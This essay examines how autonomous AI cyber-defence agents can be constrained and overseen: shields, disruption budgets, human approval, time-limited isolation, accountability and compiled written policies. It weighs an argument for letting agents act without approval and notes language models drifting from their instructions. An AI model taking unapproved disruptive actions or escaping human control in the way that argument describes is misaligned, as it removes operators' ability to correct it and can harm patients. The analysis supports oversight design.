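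Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, built a solver into a learning defender. At each step, the policy recommends an action, and the solver looks for a way to carry it out within a set of rules. If the solver finds none, the agent doesn't act, and the policy receives a penalty and must recommend another action in the same step. If the solver finds one, the agent acts, and a further check tests the results against the remaining rules and penalises any violation.

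The defender was tested on simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, resembling a smart electricity grid. An attacker spread from device to device and won by compromising half of them. A naive attacker spread at random, a stealthy one kept its risk scores low, and an aggressive one was also stealthy but could spread from more devices at once. The defender could switch on more detectors, which used energy, and could wipe and reinstall any device whose risk score passed a threshold, which it adjusted as it learned.

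The trained defender won in about 99 per cent of cases. It removed the aggressive attacker within about 27 steps, and nearly always removed the others within 100. Checking actions beforehand raised the average reward by 17 to 70 per cent, depending on the attacker. The check improved the defender's performance, probably because it stopped the defender from wasting steps on useless actions.

The check made before the agent acted covered only energy use and the minimum number of detectors on each device. The rule closest to a moral limit was a cap on the loss from wiping healthy devices, but the agent tested whether it had exceeded the cap only after wiping them. Dutta and colleagues had a good reason for this, since the agent could not be sure whether a device was healthy until it had wiped it. But this meant the cap worked as a penalty. They report rewards and speed, but not how often the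 agent exceeded the cap.

The rule about the monitors is easier to check in advance, because their access to the server depends on the network's settings, not on whether there is an intruder. The solver can then guarantee that no approved action breaks the rule, if its map of the network is correct and complete. It also has to finish in time. Dutta and colleagues accept that checking every rule before acting may be too slow, and they would check some afterwards. If a hospital has to postpone some checks, it should postpone those for the rules that protect patients last.

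The agent can also infer new rules from experience. If ending a particular connection always causes an intolerable loss, it learns to leave that connection alone, but only after seeing this happen several times. Learning this way would be reasonable for an office printer, but an agent that hadn't been told about the patient monitors would have to disconnect them repeatedly before it learned to stop.

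### Budgets for expected disruption

Constrained optimisation limits the average amount of disruption instead of forbidding particular actions. If *R* is the agent's total reward, *D* the total disruption and *d* the budget, the agent has to

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*D*] ≤ *d*,

where E means the expected value, or the average over many episodes. A common method is to use an ordinary penalty, λ*D*, but adjust the weight λ during training. When average disruption exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises λ, and when it falls below the budget, the algorithm lowers λ. The designer sets the budget and the algorithm finds the price. This makes the limit easier to discuss with a hospital, whose staff can judge "one minute a day" more easily than a weight of 1.14.

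However, a budget for the average permits severe breaches if they are rare enough. An agent could disconnect the monitors for one minute every day, or leave them connected for 1,439 days and disconnect them for 24 hours on the next. Both meet a budget of one minute a day, but the 24-hour outage could kill several patients.

Setting the budget to zero would rule out both policies in theory, because disruption cannot be negative, so its average can be zero only if it practically never happens. But the agent learns by trial and error, so it will probably exceed the budget during training, and the final policy may meet it only approximately. The average is also based on the attacks used in training and may be higher against others. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) therefore class both constrained optimisation and penalties as "soft" methods. A designer could instead limit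 the probability of any outage longer than a minute, which would deal with the 24-hour case better, but that limit too would hold only as far as training matched reality.

A budget is a sensible way to limit the small delays a filter causes, since each one matters little but they add up. Protecting the connection to the monitors instead requires a mask, a shield or a check before each action.

### When two rules collide

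The hospital might also give the agent the rules "never disconnect clinical systems" and "never let patient data leave". If an intruder then started copying patient records from the ward server to an outside address, disconnecting the server would break the first rule and leaving it connected would break the second.

Partial isolation may satisfy both rules. The agent can block the server's connections to outside addresses and other tenants but keep those to the monitors and the ward's computers. Nurses can still read charts, the alarms still work and the records stay where they are. An SMT solver could find this solution, since it searches for settings that meet every condition at once. Partial isolation is possible whenever the intruder and the ward use separate routes.

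Suppose a hospital's agent must never cut off nurses' access to patient charts and must never let an intruder copy patient records. These rules can conflict. The intruder might control a computer at the nurses' station and copy records through the same connection that the nurses use to read charts. If the agent cannot distinguish this traffic from the nurses', it can stop the theft only by cutting off the nurses. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "non-blocking" for a shield that never runs out of permitted actions. A shield that enforced both of the hospital's rules would not be non-blocking, because in this situation even doing nothing breaks a rule.

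The two rules conflict because the one about data requires an outcome. If it only prohibited the agent from sending patient data out itself, the agent could satisfy both rules by waiting, since an agent that is allowed to do nothing can generally keep any number of rules against its own actions. But it would then let the intruder take the data. The hospital therefore has good reason to want the stronger rule, and has to decide what happens when the agent cannot keep it.

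More precise rules would remove some conflicts. A rule that protects "clinical systems" might cover the software that prints ward menus, which the agent could disconnect for an hour without hurting anyone. If the rule protected only the monitors and the medication charts, the agent could stop a theft from the menu software. The hospital could also keep a clean copy of the ward server, so that the agent could move the monitors to the copy before isolating the original.

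For the remaining conflicts, the agent needs a priority order. If the hospital puts the monitors first and patient data second, the agent discards every action that would disconnect the monitors. It then chooses a remaining action that stops the theft or, if none does, the one that lets the fewest records out. Putting the monitors first is easy to defend because a patient may die within minutes of a missed alarm, but it is harder to justify putting every clinical system ahead of patient data, since the theft of psychiatric records may harm patients for years.

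A strict order has the same weakness as any absolute rule. If keeping the monitors connected comes first, the agent must let an intruder take a million records rather than disconnect them for one second. The hospital can instead count only interruptions longer than, say, ten seconds as violations, so that the agent may briefly disconnect the monitors to change the connections. Doctors and nurses should choose that limit, because they know how long a ward can safely go without the readings. If nobody chooses an order, a programmer may set one without realising it, because the software still has to do something when the rules conflict.

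Designers can look for such collisions before deploying an agent. Hsain and Almuhammadi's method determines whether any defence could follow a set of rules against every attack of a specified kind. They modelled a network of five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The defender and attacker take turns. The defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect or repair a machine, and the attacker can spread to a neighbouring machine or take down one it controls, though only twice.

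The defender has to keep two rules. Attacks must never leave the database and the backup both compromised or out of action, and at least three machines must stay running. These rules can conflict, because isolating the database protects it but leaves one fewer machine running. In one example from the study, the defender isolates the database and the attacker takes down the workstation, which leaves three machines running. If the defender then waits, the attacker can take down the gateway, which would break the second rule. The defender has to repair the workstation or reconnect the database immediately.

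The method works backwards from failure, first marking every state of the game that already breaks a rule. It then marks each state where the attacker has at least one move to a marked state, or where all the defender's moves lead to marked states. It repeats this step until no more states can be marked. The model has 150,000 states, of which 100,000 break a rule from the start. After four rounds, 126,270 were marked and 23,730 were safe. The starting state was safe, so a defence that keeps both rules exists. If the starting state had been marked, this would have proved that no defence could keep both rules, however well trained.

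Hsain and Almuhammadi applied the method to five versions of the game, and a defence existed in all of them. They then trained a defender and an attacker against each other, with both confined to the safe states. On average, 22.7 per cent of machines were clean in a version with many more connections between machines, compared with 80.7 per cent in a version without a forgotten remote-access link from the gateway to the workstation. The rules held equally in both versions, so following them does not ensure that the network is in good condition.

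The original network averaged 53.9 per cent. Requiring two machines to stay running instead of three raised this to 77.9 per cent, but removing the forgotten link raised it slightly more without weakening the rule. An operator who finds that a rule protecting users hinders defence should therefore consider changing the network before relaxing the rule.

The proof holds only for the model, in which both sides see everything, every action works as intended and the attacker can take down no more than two machines. The number of states also grows very quickly as machines are added, reaching about 469 million for ten machines under the same rules. The rule about running machines does not account for the people who use them. A compromised machine counts as running, and isolating the only server that nurses need counts the same as isolating a spare.

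### Absolute rules under uncertainty

A provider might adopt the rule "never isolate an innocent tenant", meaning one with no machine taking part in an attack. The agent never knows for certain which tenants are innocent. Jackson and Smith (2006) raise this problem for absolute moral rules in general in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche, perhaps deliberately, that will kill ten people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save the ten. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, how sure does the rescuer have to be that the skier is a murderer?

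Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers to how likely innocence must be before a rule against harming innocent people forbids an action. If any chance of innocence is enough, the agent can never isolate anyone, because there is always some chance that the alarm is false. If only certainty of innocence is enough, the rule practically never applies. The third answer is a threshold, so the provider might allow isolation whenever the chance that the tenant is innocent is at most 5 per cent.

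But permitted risks add up. Suppose the agent isolates fifty tenants, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Every isolation meets the threshold, yet the agent has an 87 per cent chance of breaking the rule and will cut off two innocent tenants on average. The problem arises with as few as two isolations, which together have a 7.8 per cent chance of including an innocent tenant. If the provider may take at most a 5 per cent risk, the agent may isolate either tenant but not both. Huemer finds this paradoxical because, if each of two actions is permissible whether or not the other is taken, it should be permissible to take both.

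The provider could apply the threshold to the whole group. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent across fifty isolations, each tenant's chance of being innocent would have to be no more than about 0.1 per cent, and across five hundred, about 0.01 per cent. Whether the agent could isolate a tenant would then depend on how many others it had isolated and on whether the provider counted by the night or by the year. Given the same evidence, a large provider would also have to leave many more attackers connected than a small one.

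Huemer draws a similar conclusion about criminal justice. Courts convict people without absolute certainty, so any working system will punish some innocent people. If knowingly punishing the innocent is always wrong, it seems wrong to set up such a system at all. A provider that deploys an agent that isolates systems is in much the same position, since it can predict that the agent will cut off some tenants by mistake, but not which ones.

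Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by asking who could object. If the rule exists because each person is entitled to object to certain treatment, the risk that matters is the risk to that person. Each of the fifty tenants can demand that the agent have strong evidence against that tenant, but cannot complain that it also had strong evidence against the other forty-nine. No single tenant faces the 87 per cent risk, which applies only to the group as a whole.

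This reply suits the provider's rule because the rule protects claims that belong to particular tenants. But if the agent isolated the same tenant on fifty occasions, with the same 4 per cent chance of error each time, that tenant alone would face the 87 per cent chance of at least one error and could reasonably object. The agent should therefore keep a running total of risk for each tenant and require stronger evidence as the total rises. The same applies to a probabilistic shield. If it allows an agent to take an independent 5 per cent risk of disconnecting the same ward's monitors on twenty occasions, the chance of at least one disconnection is 64 per cent.

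Thresholds also seem arbitrary. It is hard to explain why the agent may isolate a tenant with a 5 per cent chance of innocence but not one with a 5.1 per cent chance. Tarsney answers this with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. An absolute rule makes breaking a duty the worst possible result and fulfilling one the best:

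| | Tenant is innocent | Tenant is taking part in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave connected | Duty fulfilled (best) | Small benefit |
| Isolate | Duty broken (worst) | Larger benefit |

Leaving the tenant connected achieves at least the larger benefit only if the tenant is innocent, while isolating it does so only if it is not. If the chance of innocence is 50 per cent or more, leaving the tenant connected is therefore at least as likely to reach every level of benefit, and the agent must not isolate it. This gives a principled threshold without comparing the harms. But it is a weak limit, since it would let the agent cut off tenants that were almost as likely to be innocent as not. A provider could still choose 5 per cent, but would need a different argument for it. Tarsney also calls his answer to the problem of combined risks "intuitively imperfect".

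Huemer considers a defence based on double effect, under which the absolute rule forbids only intentional harm to the innocent. The provider could say that it intends to stop attackers and merely foresees some mistakes. Huemer replies that the question of probability returns whenever someone intentionally harms a person who may be innocent. Disconnecting the tenant the agent has identified is intentional, so the provider still has to say how much certainty is required.

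Another option is to replace the absolute rule with a large but finite penalty for isolating an innocent tenant. The agent could then add up the risks without any paradox, but Tarsney thinks this abandons most of what made the constraint distinctive. A penalty may be acceptable when the harm is a law firm losing its email for an hour, because the firm can recover and the provider can compensate it.

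A threshold for innocent tenants would do little to protect the hospital's patients. The agent may be 96 per cent sure that the ward server is attacking other tenants, but even if it is right, isolating the server would harm patients who are certainly innocent. Their protection has to come from the rule about the monitors, which applies however strong the evidence against the server is.

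## Human approval, reversible actions and the speed of attacks

A hospital and its cloud provider can agree in advance that the agent must never disconnect the patient monitors. Whether to isolate an ordinary server depends on the evidence at the time, which the hospital may want a person to weigh. Under prior approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for someone to approve it. Under supervision, it acts at once while a person watches and can stop it. Under later review, it acts alone and someone examines its record afterwards.

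Only prior approval can prevent a mistaken outage altogether. A supervisor can shorten one, and a reviewer can later correct the agent before it repeats the mistake on another hospital ward, but that correction does not help the patients already affected.

Approval can also cover a whole plan. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a level of autonomy at which a person approves a plan and the AI carries it out without asking again. At this level, the AI must stay within the plan, and people must be able to follow its progress, pause or cancel it, and roll back to an earlier checkpoint. Approving the steps together saves time, but an engineer who approves "contain the intruder on the ward's machines" may not realise that one step restarts a switch the monitors depend on. A plan should therefore list every service it will interrupt.

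A supervisor has to be awake and watching, and needs a way to stop the agent. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug", according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. But stopping an agent does not undo its actions. If it has already changed the firewall to cut off the ward server, the new rule keeps blocking traffic after the agent has shut down, so the supervisor also needs a way to restore the connection.

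### The argument from speed

The case for letting an agent act without approval runs as follows:

1. Attacks move faster than people can approve responses.
2. Waiting for approval does more harm than the mistakes of an agent that doesn't wait.
3. The agent should therefore act alone.

Two intrusions that Microsoft described in late 2026 support the first premise. Criminals have adopted ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets language models run security-testing tools. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used it to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) gives the timing of one case. Five minutes after starting its search, the attackers' agent had signed in to the victim's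 systems and begun to extract data from a store of further secrets. When some requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds. The search began on a public website, where the victim could not see it, so the victim had less than five minutes to respond.

The other victim was an internet provider. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes*, the attackers were querying subscribers' names and addresses seven minutes after the first activity that Microsoft detected. Within 13 minutes they had installed remote-control programs on three neighbouring servers. Microsoft concluded that an AI framework helped with parts of the operation, but the evidence did not show that it ran the whole attack.

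People respond more slowly than this. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. This is an expert's impression and may describe well-staffed organisations better than a hospital at night.

The two intrusions do not show how fast attacks usually are. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* makes this point about the five-minute case, and Microsoft sells the kind of automatic response that such cases seem to call for. Help Net Security reports that the FBI found some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. If an intrusion takes even an hour, there may be time to phone an engineer, but an agent can seldom determine at the first alarm whether an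 attack will be fast or slow.

Speed also makes attackers easier to notice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that rapid adaptation and duplicated effort left a large trail of activity in the attack on the internet provider. Microsoft tells defenders to look for repeated failures followed quickly by another method. The attacks that leave the least time for approval may therefore also produce the strongest evidence. An agent could be allowed to act alone when it detects that pattern but be required to get approval before acting on a single odd connection.

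### What waiting costs

The second premise compares the harm from attacks with the harm from defensive mistakes, and a vendor's account of an attack stopped in time describes only the harm from attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, explains why Chismon of the NCSC emphasises the harm from defensive mistakes. A botched attack may just fail, but a bad patch or firewall rule can break a live system. Defensive work also often lacks a clear sign of success. If an agent isolates a server and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one.

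False alarms make such mistakes common. About 84 of every 100 machines flagged by the detector described earlier were healthy, so an agent that acted on every alarm would usually disconnect people unnecessarily.

Whether waiting is worth it depends on the machine. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an intruder, and a reviewer who always reaches the right answer. Isolating the ward server at once does 40 units of harm, whether or not the alarm is false. If the agent waits for the reviewer, the ward bears those 40 units only when there is an intruder, but the intruder also does some harm, *L*, during the wait. The expected harm of waiting is

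0.5 × (*L* + 40),

which is less than 40 whenever *L* is less than 40. For an office laptop, where isolation does 1 unit of harm, waiting is better only if *L* is less than 1. The second premise is therefore usually true of laptops. It is true of the ward server only when an intruder could do a great deal of damage within minutes.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because the agent has other options. It could filter the ward server's traffic on its own authority and ask a person whether to go further. Eurasia Review instead favours refusing unauthorised requests where the data is stored, before anyone has identified a threat. For example, the ward server might release no more than fifty patients' charts an hour to any one account. That would slow a theft without disconnecting the nurses, although the hospital would need a way to lift the limit in an emergency.

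### Fifty hours of review a day

A security team that receives 500 alerts a day and spends six minutes on each needs

500 × 6 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

of review every day. Seven people on eight-hour shifts could manage it if they did nothing else and the alerts arrived evenly. Three people would leave 260 alerts unread. Six minutes is also longer than the whole of the GitHub intrusion, so a reviewer who opened that alert immediately could still have been too late.

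The three reviewers could get through all 500 alerts by spending just under three minutes on each. A dashboard would then show that a person had approved every action, but the reviewers would have had less than half the time they needed to check the evidence.

Hurried reviewers are likely to accept whatever the software suggests, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it monitored the instruments less well than those who worked without it, because they missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments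 contradicted them. Reviewing security alerts is a different task, but a reviewer seldom has a fully accurate instrument to check the agent's recommendation against, and so may find it harder to avoid deferring to the agent.

A reviewer who approves every isolation is worse than no reviewer. In the ward case, if an intruder does 10 units of harm during the wait, such a reviewer raises the expected harm from 40 units to 45, because the ward still loses its charts and any intruder gets extra time. A perfect reviewer lowers it to 25. In this case, a reviewer who approves every justified isolation must also reject more than a quarter of the mistaken ones for waiting to reduce harm.

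An operator can test for this. If later investigation shows that 84 of every 100 proposed isolations were mistaken, and the reviewer approved 95 of the 100, then at least 79 of the approvals were wrong. The operator could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's, or include a few proposals it knows are mistaken. Reviewers can also make the opposite error, since someone who has rejected eighty false alarms in a row may dismiss a real attack.

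Asking for approval less often would give reviewers more time for each request. If only 40 of the 500 alerts led to actions that could seriously harm someone, reviewing those 40 at six minutes each would take four hours. The team would first need a way to identify those 40 alerts.

### Grading authority by consequence

Chismon's post includes a framework for judging the risk of automating an action. Martin lists its five criteria: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. On an ordinary reading, reach is how many machines or people the action affects, and impact is how badly it affects them. Criticality is how much depends on the system, predictability is how well the operator knows what will happen, and reversibility is how fully someone can undo the action.

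Adding the criteria up would be a mistake. In the table below, a hospital scores two actions from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk), using invented figures:

| | Isolate the ward server | Wipe 200 screens that show visitors the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1 | 5 |
| Impact | 4 | 2 |
| Criticality | 5 | 1 |
| Predictability | 4 | 4 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

The totals are equal, but a lost visitor can ask for directions, while a patient may miss a dose. A high criticality score alone should therefore be enough to require approval. The hospital should set that score, because the provider may not know what the nurses use the server for.

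*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) proposes a stricter structure for critical infrastructure such as power grids. Operators would define an "autonomy envelope" listing what the agent may do alone, such as isolating part of a network or limiting its traffic, and which safety-critical controls it may alter automatically only under emergency authority. The envelope would also set time limits and a safe state for the agent to fall back on if its sensors fail or its confidence drops.

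Within the envelope, the agent must refer a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a set limit, or when the elapsed time, the risk or the effect on outsiders exceeds its limit. A large effect on outsiders therefore requires referral even when the risk score is small. While it waits, the agent either requests authorisation or continues with reduced powers. Yazdinejad and colleagues would judge the limits by how often the agent asks unnecessarily and how often it fails to ask when it should.

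In a shared cloud, these rules could bring back the fifty hours of review. Every tenant is an outsider to the provider, so if the limit on outside effects were low, a person would have to review almost every isolation. The provider would have to base the limit on how much harm outsiders would suffer, and accept that its agent will sometimes disconnect a tenant's spare machine without asking.

A simpler way to record these decisions is the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table devised by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser. Each row covers one kind of work, such as removing phishing emails, and lists how independently the AI may act, who answers for its actions, where a person can approve or reverse them, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. The five levels of autonomy range from a person doing all the work to an AI that people only audit afterwards. The same agent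 can have different levels for reading data, changing settings, sending messages, spending money and deleting things.

Zeltser wants an agent to earn autonomy through its track record, lose it after mistakes, and hold it only until a set date. A significant change to the agent's model also requires a new decision about its autonomy, because the earlier version earned the trust. Morley (2026), in *On Earned Autonomy*, compares this process to the immune system, which acts without approval because evolution has already tested its responses. The comparison also suggests a risk, since immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect.

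An agent's safety record takes longest to build for the actions where it matters most. To be reasonably confident that an agent wrongly isolates machines less than 1 per cent of the time, a provider needs about 300 isolations without a mistake, because an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 by luck. The provider might collect that many from office laptops in a few months, but they would be weak evidence of how the agent handles ward servers. If the agent isolates two ward servers a year, 300 isolations would take 150 years. For rare and dangerous actions, the provider therefore has to rely on rehearsals and human approval.

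Commercial products already offer similar levels of authority. Morpheus, from D3 Security, has several modes. In one, the software investigates and recommends, and an analyst approves every action that changes a system. In another, it drafts a response plan and carries it out after approval, with extra checks on high-impact commands. For the highest-risk playbooks, D3 recommends a mode that uses no AI and follows a fixed script, which is easier to predict but no better at recognising a false alarm.

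### What can be undone

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo an action and its consequences. An agent can withdraw a firewall rule in a second, but a hospital ward server that the rule cut off from patient monitors may need several more minutes to reconnect and catch up. If a patient's heart stops while the server is disconnected and no alarm sounds, withdrawing the rule does not undo the harm to the patient.

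The Security Autonomy Matrix is vulnerable to this confusion. It puts isolating a machine in the same class as editing a support ticket, because the agent can undo either without a saved copy. It puts stopping a running program in a stricter class, with deletions. This ordering is reasonable for an office computer, but on a hospital ward, stopping a malicious program could be far safer than isolating the server it runs on. The matrix does allow for the harm a wrong change can do before someone notices it, and a hospital could give its clinical servers their own row. But the hospital would have to consider more than whether settings can be restored to see why it should.

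An action can also become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. On most hospital wards, losing access to charts for ten seconds is a nuisance, but losing it for ten minutes may delay an injection. Timing matters too. A law firm that loses its email at noon can catch up after lunch, unless a court deadline passes at one o'clock. The client may then lose the case, and compensation would not reverse that. An agent should therefore consider an action's likely duration and the time of day when rating how reversible it is.

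Operators need to test that they can reverse an agent's actions. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs recommends approving whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance if each system has a clear owner and the operator has tested how to roll the change back. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need a person's approval. For the ward, a useful test would be to isolate a copy of the server, reconnect it, and check that charts and alarms reach the nurses again.

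Reversible actions are valuable because they leave room to correct a mistake. If an agent wrongly isolates a payroll clerk's laptop, the clerk loses an hour, but if it fails to disconnect an intruder who steals salary and bank details, those details can never become secret again. Reversibility therefore favours isolating the laptop. It gives no clear answer on a hospital ward, where an outage and an intruder could both do permanent harm, so the agent has to compare how likely and how serious each harm would be.

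### Isolation with a time limit

Isolation is easier to reverse if it ends automatically. In the autonomy envelope that Yazdinejad and colleagues describe, automatic actions expire after a set time unless a person renews them. The provider's agent might isolate a ward's chart server for fifteen minutes and phone the on-call engineer. The isolation continues if the engineer confirms the intrusion, but the agent reconnects the server if nobody answers.

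With ordinary isolation, a false alarm at three in the morning can leave a hospital ward without charts until someone arrives at eight. If isolation ends after fifteen minutes unless someone confirms it, the ward gets its charts back even if the engineer sleeps through the call. The limit also gives the provider a stronger reason to staff its night shift, since its protection now depends on somebody answering.

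But the time limit also helps a patient attacker. Malware on the isolated server can try to contact the attacker every minute until a connection succeeds. This works whenever the isolation ends, so randomly varying the time limit does not stop it. An attacker who controls the timing can also strike on a holiday weekend, when the engineer is least likely to answer.

The agent therefore has to use the fifteen minutes. It can save evidence, cancel stolen passwords, and move the nurses to a clean copy of the server. If it cannot remove the intruder in time, it should reconnect the server through a filter that allows connections only with the ward's own computers. The intruder may still damage the charts but will find it harder to steal them or reach other tenants.

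The rules also have to cover what the agent may do when a fifteen-minute isolation ends. If it can isolate the server again for the same alarm, four isolations in a row would cause an hour's outage that no person approved. A ban on repeat isolations would leave the intruder free to act after the first fifteen minutes. The provider could require new evidence for each isolation and allow no more than, say, thirty minutes of isolation a night without a person's confirmation. After that, the agent would leave the filter in place and keep calling for confirmation.

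Office laptops should have the opposite default and stay isolated until someone reconnects them. Isolating a laptop by mistake does little harm, but reconnecting an infected one could let malware spread. The default for each machine when nobody responds should depend on whether a forgotten outage or a returning intruder would do more harm there.

### Who answers for a mistaken outage

According to Martin, Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that a failed defence can look much like an attack to some board members if either brings down the company's systems, although they can reprimand only the defender.

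Yazdinejad and colleagues think this arrangement fails when responses have to be very fast. They say a "governance latency gap" exists when safe operation requires action faster than human judgement, authorisation or accountability procedures allow. In their example, a power grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, but approving this takes minutes or longer. A regulator who later asks who disconnected the substation may find that no person did so at the time.

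Yazdinejad and colleagues would move accountability to the design stage, with people approving the agent's limits before it runs and answering for what it does within them. They acknowledge that this spreads responsibility across designers, vendors, operators and owners.

One objection is that designers cannot foresee every case. Suppose the hospital moves its medication charts to a server that the provider's records still label "test". The agent isolates the server at once, as its limits allow, and a patient misses a medicine. It seems unfair to blame the vendor's programmers, who had never heard of the ward, or the engineer who approved the limits after reading an inventory that was correct at the time.

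The objection shows that no designer can answer for every outcome, but each party can answer for what it knew or could have found out, and much of what led to the outage was foreseeable. Inventories go out of date everywhere, so someone should have limited how long the agent could rely on a label without rechecking it. The hospital knew that it had moved the charts and could have told the provider. The provider could have required the hospital to report such moves, and it could have noticed that nurses had begun to use a supposed test machine.

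In Global Security Mag, Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape proposes a similar division of legal liability, based on control, causation, intent and duty of care. An operator that gave an agent excessive authority and too little supervision would be liable for negligent deployment, an integrator for an unsafe installation, and a model's developer for foreseeable defects that contributed to the harm. When liability is shared, each party may blame the others while the patient waits for an explanation. The hospital's contract should therefore name one organisation that deals with the patient first and settles the division of liability afterwards.

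The NCSC warns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, that problems can be harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions. The provider should therefore decide before deployment who approves the agent's actions, who watches it and who can stop it. These people also need enough time and authority. A night-shift analyst who has three minutes per alert, and whose manager expects agreement with the software, has little control over the result. If the provider blames that analyst for approving a bad decision to isolate a system, the approval step has mainly protected its designers from blame.

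All of this depends on records. Yazdinejad and colleagues want logs that link each event to the data the agent received, its assessment, the action it took, and the versions of the model and policy in force. Cryptographic protection would make later changes to the logs detectable, and outside parties could check them. For the ward, the log should also show when the nurses lost access to their charts and when they regained it. The hospital should be able to see the log without asking the provider to investigate itself.

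## Written instructions for language-model defenders

A doctor can judge a limit such as "do not disrupt patient care", but probably not the firewall settings that would enforce it. An agent built on a large language model can receive the limit in the doctor's own words. The operator adds the sentence to the system prompt, the standing text that the model processes with each new batch of alerts, and the model takes it into account when it proposes an action. The operator only has to edit the sentence to change the limit.

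Designers like written limits mainly because such limits can cover cases nobody listed. Suppose an intruder controls the computer that monitors the temperature of a hospital's blood fridge. No playbook mentions this computer, and a table of penalties would probably class it as office equipment. A language model may still infer that disconnecting it could spoil blood that patients need. If the prompt forbids "disproportionate" disruption, the model can compare that risk with what the intruder is doing, even though nobody has defined what "disproportionate" means for blood fridges.

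Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework*, built a cloud defender that accepts instructions in ordinary language. A language model plans the defence with advice from human experts, while smaller agents trained by reinforcement learning carry out actions such as isolating a machine. They divide the work this way because language models plan well but handle numbers and exact commands poorly. They suggest that human advice can make up for algorithms' weakness in "ethical trade-offs", but their main results concern how much of the network stays available and how well the defender adapts to new conditions.

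### What the model takes the words to mean

The instruction "Do not disrupt patient care" is ambiguous. It could cover slowing the charts by two seconds, or a billing outage that delays a patient's discharge. An intruder who encrypts the charts also disrupts care, so the instruction could be a reason either to isolate the ward server or to leave it connected. A nurse would settle these questions from experience of the ward, but a model has to rely on its training text, where the advice conflicts. Sleeba C and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, a survey of tools for police officers who are first to reach a cybercrime, note that some public advisories recommend shutting a machine down at once to stop ransomware, while others say to disconnect it first.

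The model also needs facts that the instruction does not contain. If the provider's inventory lists the ward server only as "app-server-14", a model could interpret the instruction correctly and still cut off access to the charts.

A language model may also interpret the same instruction differently each time. It usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same alerts may lead to isolation on one run and filtering on the next. The security engineer Niels Provos warns in *IronCurtain* that a prompt that blocks a dangerous action today might approve it tomorrow. He adds that models drift from their instructions during long conversations, even if nobody is trying to mislead them. This is a particular concern in a long incident, when the model may process hours of logs after reading the one sentence about patients. The hospital therefore cannot tell from the wording alone what the agent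 will do.

### Turning the sentence into rules

Provos concludes that enforcement has to happen outside the model. He built IronCurtain, an open-source research prototype, for general personal assistants that work with files, code and web searches, not for network defence. It is still a documented example of turning plain English into rules that software can check. The user writes a "constitution" for the assistant, and IronCurtain compiles it into a fixed policy.

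Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* describes how to turn a constitution into rules for each tool. A language model drafts the rules from a library of verified building blocks. A generator then creates test scenarios to find gaps and contradictions, a verifier compares the rules with the original intent, and a judge revises them until they fit the constitution as closely as it can make them.

In Provos's example, the constitution lets an assistant do anything locally with git, a tool that programmers use to record versions of their code, but requires a person's approval for all other git operations. The compiled policy allows commands that view or save work on the user's own machine, and escalates to a person those that exchange code with another computer, such as push and pull. This rule is easy to translate because "local" corresponds to a definite list of commands. A rule about "patient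 care" is harder to translate because the same firewall command may be harmless on one machine and dangerous on another.

The hospital would therefore have to label its machines. It might end up with a policy that denies isolation of any machine labelled "clinical", escalates other changes to a network segment that contains one, and allows everything else. Applied to five situations, the policy would work like this:

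| What the agent proposes | Policy's answer | What the proposal would do to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the ward's chart server | Deny | Nurses would lose the charts |
| Isolate the login server, labelled "office" | Allow | Nurses could not log in to read the charts |
| Isolate a training server, labelled "clinical" | Deny | Nothing |
| Restart a switch in the ward's segment | Escalate | The monitors might lose their connection |
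| Nothing, while an intruder encrypts the charts | None, as there is no request to check | Nurses would lose the charts |

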